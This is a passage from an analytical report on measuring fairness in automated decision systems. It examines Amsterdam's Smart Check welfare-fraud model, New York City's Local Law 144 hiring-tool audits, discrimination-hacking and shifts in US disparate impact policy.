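Other agencies followed. In July the Education Department said it would treat school policies that harm one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceeded its authority and in effect required companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal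 histories, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). The EEOC had also planned to issue its final rule withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines in November, to take effect in January 2027, but had apparently not published it by early December.

Federal agencies have changed their position much more than the law has. Crowell & Moring stresses that the June opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. The National Law Review adds that some states and cities are moving the other way by setting their own disparate impact standards and requiring audits of hiring software, as New York City does.

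Both sides of this dispute appeal to equal treatment. The administration considers it unfair in itself to push employers to consider race, while defenders of disparate impact think it unfair to exclude a group through a neutral practice that serves no real need. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, pointed to the growing use of AI hiring tools that may have built-in biases. Mulligan and colleagues trace the same division in constitutional law, where judges disagree about whether equality permits remedies for existing racism or requires government to ignore race.

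An impact ratio cannot show which side is right, because the two sides disagree about whether unequal results matter when nobody intended them. Selbst and colleagues conclude that writing a definition of fairness into code means picking a side, and that doing so without an open process is undemocratic. This is a good argument against settling the question inside a software package, but a weaker one against measurement, because declining to measure can also favour a side. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, one commentator called the proposal ironic, because employers can use the same data to defend themselves.

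### What the public makes of fairness metrics

An open process would require people to understand the definitions they are asked to choose between. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two online surveys. In the first, 147 adults read a plain-language version of demographic parity, set in a scenario such as hiring. They answered nine comprehension questions, for example whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it does not). The average score was 6.2. People who disagreed with the rule in their written comments averaged 7.02, while those who agreed with it averaged 5.50.

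The second survey randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules: demographic parity, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, or equality of both error rates. People who understood their rule better again tended to view it more negatively, but the correlation was only −0.11, so comprehension accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in opinions. This result pools all four rules, so it is weak evidence about demographic parity in particular.

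Neither survey shows that understanding a metric makes people dislike it. Someone who dislikes a rule may read it more carefully, and education may affect both comprehension and opinion. In the second survey, people with a university degree scored about 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school. Saha and colleagues worry that the people most exposed to biased systems may be the least able to object to a metric. A developer who cites public approval of a fairness rule should at least check that those who approved understood what it required.

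### Clear cases of unfairness

People who disagree about the limits of a concept can still agree about many cases. If an employer's software rejects every qualified woman because she is a woman, both sides of the disparate impact dispute will call it unfair. Gallie's argument does not imply that all opinions about fairness are equally good, or that a company may ignore a large gap between groups.

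Mulligan and colleagues suggest treating fairness metrics as tests for particular kinds of unfairness rather than as sufficient conditions for fairness. The impossibility theorems guarantee that most real systems will fail at least one test, so a failure is a reason to ask for an explanation, not proof of wrongdoing. Even the Office of Legal Counsel leaves room for this use, describing disparate impact as an evidentiary tool "to smoke out intentional discrimination", as quoted in CWC. A regulator could therefore use a low impact ratio to decide which employers to question, but a high ratio would rule out only one kind of problem.

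## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model as a test of the critiques

When Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, it used a fairness metric to check for one kind of unfairness. The city adjusted the model until it passed this check, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and abandoned it after disappointing results. The fullest analysis is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Its reporters obtained the model from the city, along with the model's results for several groups of applicants.

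### What the city built

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of cases. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that people who receive too much have to pay it back, so the aim was to keep applicants out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

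Smart Check used 15 features of each application, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose a type of model that lets staff see which features raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went forward for further checks.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which city staff had labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that staff could interpret this label differently, and caseworkers may have applied it unfairly to some groups. The past cases were also unusual because someone had already found them suspicious. More than half were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the city's beneficiaries.

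### Two verdicts on the first model

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model. The last row follows from the two rows above it.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |

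The share of a group that the model wrongly flags equals the group's false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing wrong. Dividing the wrongly flagged share by the false positive rate therefore gives the share with nothing wrong, which is 53 percent for Dutch applicants (13.70/25.86) and 40 percent for non-Dutch applicants (17.68/43.88). The base rate, the share with something wrong, is 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants.

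Among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged, so the model was unfair to them by the false positive rate. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so the model was unfair to Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate. The same pattern appeared in COMPAS, and the impossibility theorems apply here too.

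The city chose to equalise the measure in the fourth row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Officials had considered what an unjustified investigation does to people and wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the harm to vulnerable groups.

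The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city needs to check only the applications that the model flags. To calculate the false positive rate, it would also need to know how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

But the false positive share can make a gap look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch ones, but their false positive share was only 1.3 times as high, because fewer of them had nothing wrong according to the labels. If the city had brought both groups to a share of 15 percent, with these base rates the false positive rates would still be 28 percent for Dutch applicants and 37 percent for non-Dutch ones. The model would pass the city's test even though non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong were still more likely to be flagged.

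### Reweighting the data

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women, according to the Pulitzer Center.

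Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers. They were biased in the opposite direction, more often sending women and Dutch nationals for investigation without cause.

To correct the model's bias on nationality, the city reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. The standard method gives each case the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

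In an invented example, staff have labelled 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants investigation-worthy. Each labelled non-Western case gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.5)/0.3, or 0.83, and each labelled Western case gets 1.25. The weights are reversed for the remaining cases. After weighting, half of each group appears investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to associate non-Western applicants with errors. Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern.

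On the city's test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, which is stronger than what the theorems prove. In the original model, the flag rates and the false positive rates both disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, so a single change could narrow both gaps. The false discovery rate disadvantaged Dutch applicants, so it conflicted with the other two measures.

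Reweighting also increased the bias against full-time parents, who were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows how such harms can stay hidden. It uses simulations, designed with medical screening in mind, in which every person's true status is known. When a minority group had the higher base rate, reweighting increased the share of that group's true cases that a model missed, from 30.7 to 36.8 percent. About three-quarters of the improvement in equality came from making this group worse off, which is called levelling down. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

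The harm is different in welfare checks because a missed case spares someone an investigation, though it may leave them with a debt later. Unlike Smart Check, the simulated models also had access to each person's group. Reweighting Smart Check could therefore change only how it treated features such as assets or addresses. People in other groups share those features, which may be why some of the burden fell on parents.

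### The welfare recipients' objections

The city also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, after several meetings, the council called for the project to end. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory and that the city was using people's data without democratic control. It also argued that the intrusion was disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

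The developers removed age and some other variables and carried on. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, told reporters that "everyone was against it".

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the data by nationality would not guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Like the council, he wanted the city to stop, regardless of the bias test results.

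Before the pilot, the city publicly claimed that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The claim appears in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The entry, which was last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim.

### The 2023 pilot

*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, reports that Smart Check scored 1,582 real applications in the pilot and flagged 408. Staff went through a checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to send it to an investigator. Figures on flags therefore do not show who later faced a home visit, which is an example of the framing trap.

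The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Its nationality bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Accounts differ on how well the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. No one can settle the disagreement by comparing the two methods directly, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

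In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Which critique explains the failure?

The conflict between metrics explains why some group could have complained about any version of the model, but not why this version failed. The city judged Smart Check by the same metric before and during the pilot, and the theorems allow two groups to have equal false positive shares.

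A badly set threshold probably explains much of the increase in investigations. Lighthouse Reports found many more false positives relative to false negatives in the pilot than before, which suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. It was chosen for data in which more than half the cases merited investigation, so it was likely to flag too many people among applicants in general. Raising it would have been easy. But the same threshold applied to everyone, so this does not explain why the bias changed direction.

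The change in population could also have upset the balance between groups. In the example where both groups had a false positive share of 15 percent, the false positive rates were 28 percent for Dutch applicants and 37 percent for non-Dutch ones. If the model and those rates stayed the same but only 20 percent of each group had something wrong, the model would wrongly flag 23 percent of Dutch applicants and 30 percent of non-Dutch ones. That shift would have harmed non-Dutch applicants more, but Dutch applicants did worse in the pilot, so a general fall in base rates is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The kinds of people applying within each group may also have changed since 2022.

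Poor labels are harder to rule out, because they affect the test as well as the model. City staff decided which flags were mistakes, and no independent record shows whether they were right, which is a problem of construct validity. The pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as were the caseworkers. This may be a coincidence, but if staff cleared flagged women more readily than flagged men with similar applications, the model would appear to have wrongly flagged more women.

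Some of the bias may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were mistakes. A 22 percent difference would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. If the model treated women and men alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight. This fits the city's view that its bias analysis was inconclusive better than the view that the pilot revealed a definite new bias, although the same ratio would be stronger evidence of bias if more of the flags were mistakes.

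The available data cannot separate the effects of changes in the applicants, inconsistent labels and chance. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the reporters' tests and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports believes this arrangement was the first of its kind, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The totals cover eight groupings, such as gender and Dutch citizenship, one at a time, so they cannot be used to test de Zwart's worry about women with a migration background.

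Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have supplied wrong figures, though it saw no sign of this. It was more concerned that the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets. The figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

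The objection to the model's purpose does not depend on any of these figures. De Zwart thought it wrong to judge people by what others had done, and suggested an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Adding safeguards may not satisfy people who object to the purpose. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in such systems and did not change their basic rejection of them.

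Caseworkers also judge applicants by their past experience of other people, which weakens this objection. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated. Her council's strongest argument was about proportionality, which requires a judgement about how much intrusion is acceptable to find a small number of problems. Even a perfectly equal false positive share would not have answered that argument.

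### The case that the metrics worked

One can also read the pilot as a success for measurement. The city checked its model on real applicants, saw a warning sign and stopped within months. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Without figures for each group, Amsterdam might have kept using Smart Check because it seemed efficient, and it would not have learned about its caseworkers' biases.

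But the same metric had also given the city confidence to start the pilot. The useful evidence came from measuring what the model did in practice, and the decision to stop depended on an official willing to act on an uncertain result. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias".

The city then went back to caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". If both processes were biased, the city needed to know which did less harm. A pilot that ran both at once on more applications could have helped to show that.

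Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can do this, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. The local audit office had raised a similar point shortly before. The city executive replied on 10 October in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), accepting a recommendation to discuss with the elected council how much certainty to aim for. It promised proposals for the first half of 2024, by which time Smart Check had ended.

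## Claims of compliance and New York City's hiring audits

Amsterdam claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice. It based this claim on tests of past applications, but the pilot gave different results. A reader judging such a claim needs to know which version of the system it covers and which applicants the city tested that version on.

### The parts of a compliance claim

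Suppose the company with the hypothetical hiring screener makes a more careful claim. It says that version 3 of the screener, which it uses for call-centre jobs, had an impact ratio of 0.8 among last year's 200 applicants, and that the screener therefore meets the four-fifths rule and complies with federal discrimination law. This claim has six parts, and each can be challenged on different grounds.

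| Part | What the company says | A possible challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3 of the screener | The company has since moved to version 4. |
| Use | Its own call-centre hiring | The figures come from other employers, who set different cut-offs. |
| Population and data | Last year's 200 applicants | Many more people applied but did not state their race. |
| Metric | The impact ratio | A positive decision is much less reliable for one group than for the other. |
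| Threshold | 0.8 | Agencies chose 0.8 to decide what to investigate, not to define discrimination. |
| Legal duty | Federal discrimination law | The law also asks whether the screener is job related and whether a less harmful alternative exists. |

The claim holds only if all six parts do. More data or a better calculation could answer a challenge about the applicants, but not one about the threshold or the legal duty, which depend on what the law requires. Many public claims are much vaguer. A company that says only that its tool "passed a bias audit" leaves out all six parts, so nobody outside the company can tell what evidence would prove the claim wrong.

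### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish some of this information. An employer that uses a covered tool must get the yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

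If a tool only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Few employers use the median as their cut-off, and a different cut-off can produce a very different impact ratio. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them come from one group, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

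The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, and one that publishes nothing has broken the law even if its covered tool has a ratio of 1. A different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the ban on discrimination. An audit can therefore support a claim that an employer met its duty to audit, but the employer needs other evidence to show that it does not discriminate.

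### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and position as one audit. The city keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

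Many reports left out basic parts of the claim. The researchers could not identify the job in 62 percent of audits. In 86 percent, they could not identify the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants.

The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share results from the same analyses.

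An auditor may use test data when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and about 16 percent of reports did so. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another report's test data every group had the same selection rate. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so auditors cannot use them to learn how the tool treats real people.

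In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier finding from *Null Compliance* that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, at least one would do so 56 percent of the time. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, especially when the group is small. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

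Despite these gaps, some companies drew broad conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 percent of the audits. Auditors leave these applicants out of the impact ratios but must report how many there were, so readers can calculate how much including them could change the ratios.

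Suppose n applicants are known to belong to a group, s of them were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group. Gerchick and colleagues consider the extreme case in which all the unknown applicants belong to this group. Its selection rate is lowest if the employer rejected all of them and highest if it selected all of them:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Dividing by the rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. For example, if 40 of 100 known applicants were selected and the top group's rate is 0.5, the reported ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. With 50 applicants of unknown group, the selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, or 0.27 to 0.6. The ratio could then be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. (A value above 1 means that this group would itself become the most selected.)

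When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, 70 percent of the lower bounds fell below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, 28 percent of the lower bounds would be below 0.8. In the example, if half the known applicants belong to the group, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would too, and the lower bound would rise to 0.64.

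Even under the milder assumption, the employer may have rejected every unknown member of the group, so neither figure estimates how many tools actually have low ratios. The employer could narrow the range considerably, because it knows how many of the unknown applicants it selected. If it selected 20 of the 50, the range in the example shrinks from 0.53–1.2 to about 0.62–1, with the top group's rate held at 0.5. The law does not require audits to report this number, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that they do.

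### Discrimination-hacking

An employer or vendor can also end up with a misleading metric by testing many models and choosing the one that looks fairest on a particular sample, which then turns out to be less fair in use. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers repeat an analysis in different ways until one gives a statistically significant result. Discrimination-hacking can be deliberate or accidental.

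Suppose a vendor has ten versions of a screener, each with a true impact ratio of 0.75. It tests each version on a separate sample, and chance typically moves the measured ratio by about 0.05 in either direction. Each version has about a 16 percent chance of scoring 0.8 or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten will is about 82 percent. A vendor that reported only the best result could therefore present a ratio of 0.8 or more, even though the true ratio of every version is still 0.75.

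Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between the rates at which men and women received a positive prediction. They did this ten times, each time randomly splitting the data into training and test sets. The table compares the average gap with the gap on the split most favorable to logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

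| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the chosen division |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

On average, logistic regression was by far the least fair of the four models, but it looked the fairest on the chosen division. Someone who tested the models only once could have picked it in good faith.

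Changing the population can have a similar effect. In another experiment, the researchers trained and tested the models on applications from Boston's county, where the gap for logistic regression was 8.7 percent. In a more rural area nearby, it was 30.6 percent. A developer who knew this could choose to test only in the city.

Searching among models can also help applicants. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains that for almost any imperfect model, another exists that is about as accurate but makes different predictions, and that with some effort a developer can almost certainly find one with smaller disparities. Black and colleagues agree that developers should search for such models, and also want them to record every analysis they run and register their fairness tests in advance. A developer can check whether the improvement is real by testing the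 chosen model on data not used in the search.

US courts have long expected people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity is not just the result of chance or a convenient choice of measurement. Black and colleagues also think a company that says its model is fair should have to meet the same standard.

Local Law 144 makes this kind of selection possible, since auditors can choose the period, the pool of employers and sometimes the test data. Auditors also calculate the impact ratio differently. Each group's selection rate should be divided by that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If the top group has a selection rate of 60 percent and an auditor instead compares everyone with the next group, at 50 percent, a third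 group with a rate of 44 percent gets a ratio of 0.88 instead of 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues do not show that anyone made these choices to get a better result, but readers of the audits usually could not tell whether anyone had.

### Symbolic compliance

A company can publish an accurate metric without changing how it hires. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights laws that left their duties vague. Many created policies, offices and complaint procedures that made them look compliant whether or not managers treated workers differently, a practice researchers call symbolic compliance. Courts often accepted these measures as evidence of compliance.

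Ogbanufe (2026), in *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance*, interprets gaps in the demographic data of Local Law 144 audits as symbolic compliance. The share of applicants with missing data ranged from under 3 percent to over 50 percent in the audits she analysed. Missing data is weak evidence of symbolic compliance by itself, because applicants may decline to state their race and an employer has no other lawful way to be sure of it. Better evidence would be what employers did after seeing a low ratio, such as changing the tool or its cut-off, but the law does not require them to report this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require audits to name who reviewed the results and explain how the organisation acts on them.

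### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers have not published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as jobseekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a screening tool's score 60 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent needs an audit. If it reverses the weights, it may not need one, even though the software is identical.

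Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. A missing audit might mean that an employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or has decided to hide a bad result. The study calls this null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law, so researchers can count only the employers that comply.

Null compliance also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. An employer that publishes a low ratio may attract a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the law's fines. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may help explain why nearly all the ratios it found were above 0.8. If employers with worse results tend not to publish them, the published audits make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

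### The city's enforcement

Enforcement has relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know that a tool scored them, let alone whether the law covers it. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP, the department responsible for the law.

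DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These were not legal findings, and one company could account for several, but the difference suggests that DCWP missed problems visible in public documents. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. DLA Piper reports that DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

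DCWP now has more capacity to enforce the law. It has a larger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

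### A fair average across unequal jobs

Better enforcement would not fix a metric that combines the wrong data. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues examined about 4.2 million applications that employers had screened between 2018 and 2022 with software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then compared their play with current employees' play and either recommended them or did not.

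The vendor's own researchers had earlier combined all applications and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under federal guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues also found no such gap in the combined data, but they did find some when they examined each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some low ratios by chance, so they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5 percent.

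| Group | Recommended, all applications | Impact ratio, all applications | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

About 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. If the software had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 29,320.

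An average can hide such gaps. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for warehouse jobs and another 100 from each apply for finance jobs. The software recommends 60 members of group A and 40 of group B for the warehouse, and the reverse for finance. Overall it recommends half of each group, for an impact ratio of 1, but the ratio within each job is 0.67. Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the researchers had found roughly this kind of balance. The opposite happened at Berkeley in the 1970s, where a gap in total admissions disappeared within departments.

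Federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, but New York's guidance does not address the difference between this approach and pooling data across jobs. Bommasani and colleagues say that the city's worked example seems to merge data across positions and even employers. An auditor who followed the example could report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants to pymetrics positions without error. Pooling helps statistically because many positions attract too few applicants for a reliable test. An audit could report both the pooled ratio and separate ratios for positions with enough applicants.

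The study did not examine Local Law 144 audits, and its data ends before the law took effect. It covers one vendor, whose games may differ from résumé scanners. About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. A practice with adverse impact may still be justified, so they cannot say whether any employer broke the law.

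Their results also bear on discrimination-hacking. The vendor says it tries to remove bias from each model before use, and a vendor-funded study of seven models found that they had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact in use. They do not establish why, but one possible explanation is that the population changed between training and use, as in the Boston experiment.

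They found another problem that no impact ratio would detect. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10 percent from all four. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 42 percent, only about 3 percent would have been rejected from all four. Applicants' game results carried over between applications for up to 330 days, and some employers used the same model, so the applications were not fully independent. An employer that audits only its own hiring cannot see when its applicants are being rejected everywhere else, and the people affected may not share a race or sex.

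### The case for the law

Most of the figures that critics of Local Law 144 dispute exist because of the law. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate their bounds only because the law makes auditors report how many applicants are of unknown race or sex. The Comptroller could check the department's work because employers had to post their audits. *Null Compliance* criticises the law but accepts that it increased public information about hiring tools and created a market for auditors.

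Bommasani and colleagues got their data because pymetrics agreed to share it, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union does for large online platforms.

There is also a case for not setting a pass mark. A mark of 0.8 would give companies a target when choosing data and models, and would treat a rough guide for investigators as a definition of discrimination. But if a low ratio does not count as a violation, someone has to investigate it, and the law makes nobody responsible for doing so. Applicants were supposed to use the audits to decide where to apply, which is unrealistic when the audits are hard to find and most employers have none.

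*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because they do not know which employers use covered tools or how those tools performed before the law took effect. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. A missing audit would then be much easier to identify as a violation, provided the law also gave employers less freedom to decide that it does not apply to them.

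## How applicants, journalists and regulators contest fairness claims

New York's hiring law requires employers to publish impact ratios but makes no one responsible for acting on a low one. People who doubt a fairness claim have to find their own way to challenge it, and their options depend on what they object to.

### Four kinds of challenge

| Challenge | Who can usually raise it | Where | Evidence needed |
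|---|---|---|---|
| The number is wrong | Regulators, auditors, reporters with access to the data | Audits, investigations, court | The underlying records and the method of calculation |
| Another metric matters more | Journalists, researchers, expert witnesses | Court, the press, consultations on standards | Results on the other metric, and a reason why it fits the harm better |
| No metric answers the complaint | The person the decision affected | Appeals, tribunals, data protection authorities | An account of how someone reached the decision |
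| The system should not exist | Residents, unions, advisory councils | Legislatures, city councils, public procurement | Arguments about purpose, necessity and alternatives |

Organisations find it hard to defend a wrong number, but outsiders can seldom prove the error without the organisation's records. Outsiders need no data to oppose a system outright, but organisations can often ignore them. For example, Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to drop its fraud model, and the city continued with it. ProPublica's case against COMPAS was about which metric matters, and reporters could make it only because Florida's public records law gave them access to the scores.

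Organisations sometimes answer a different challenge from the one raised. If an applicant asks why a company rejected her and it cites an impact ratio of 0.95, the figure may be accurate but does not explain her rejection.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

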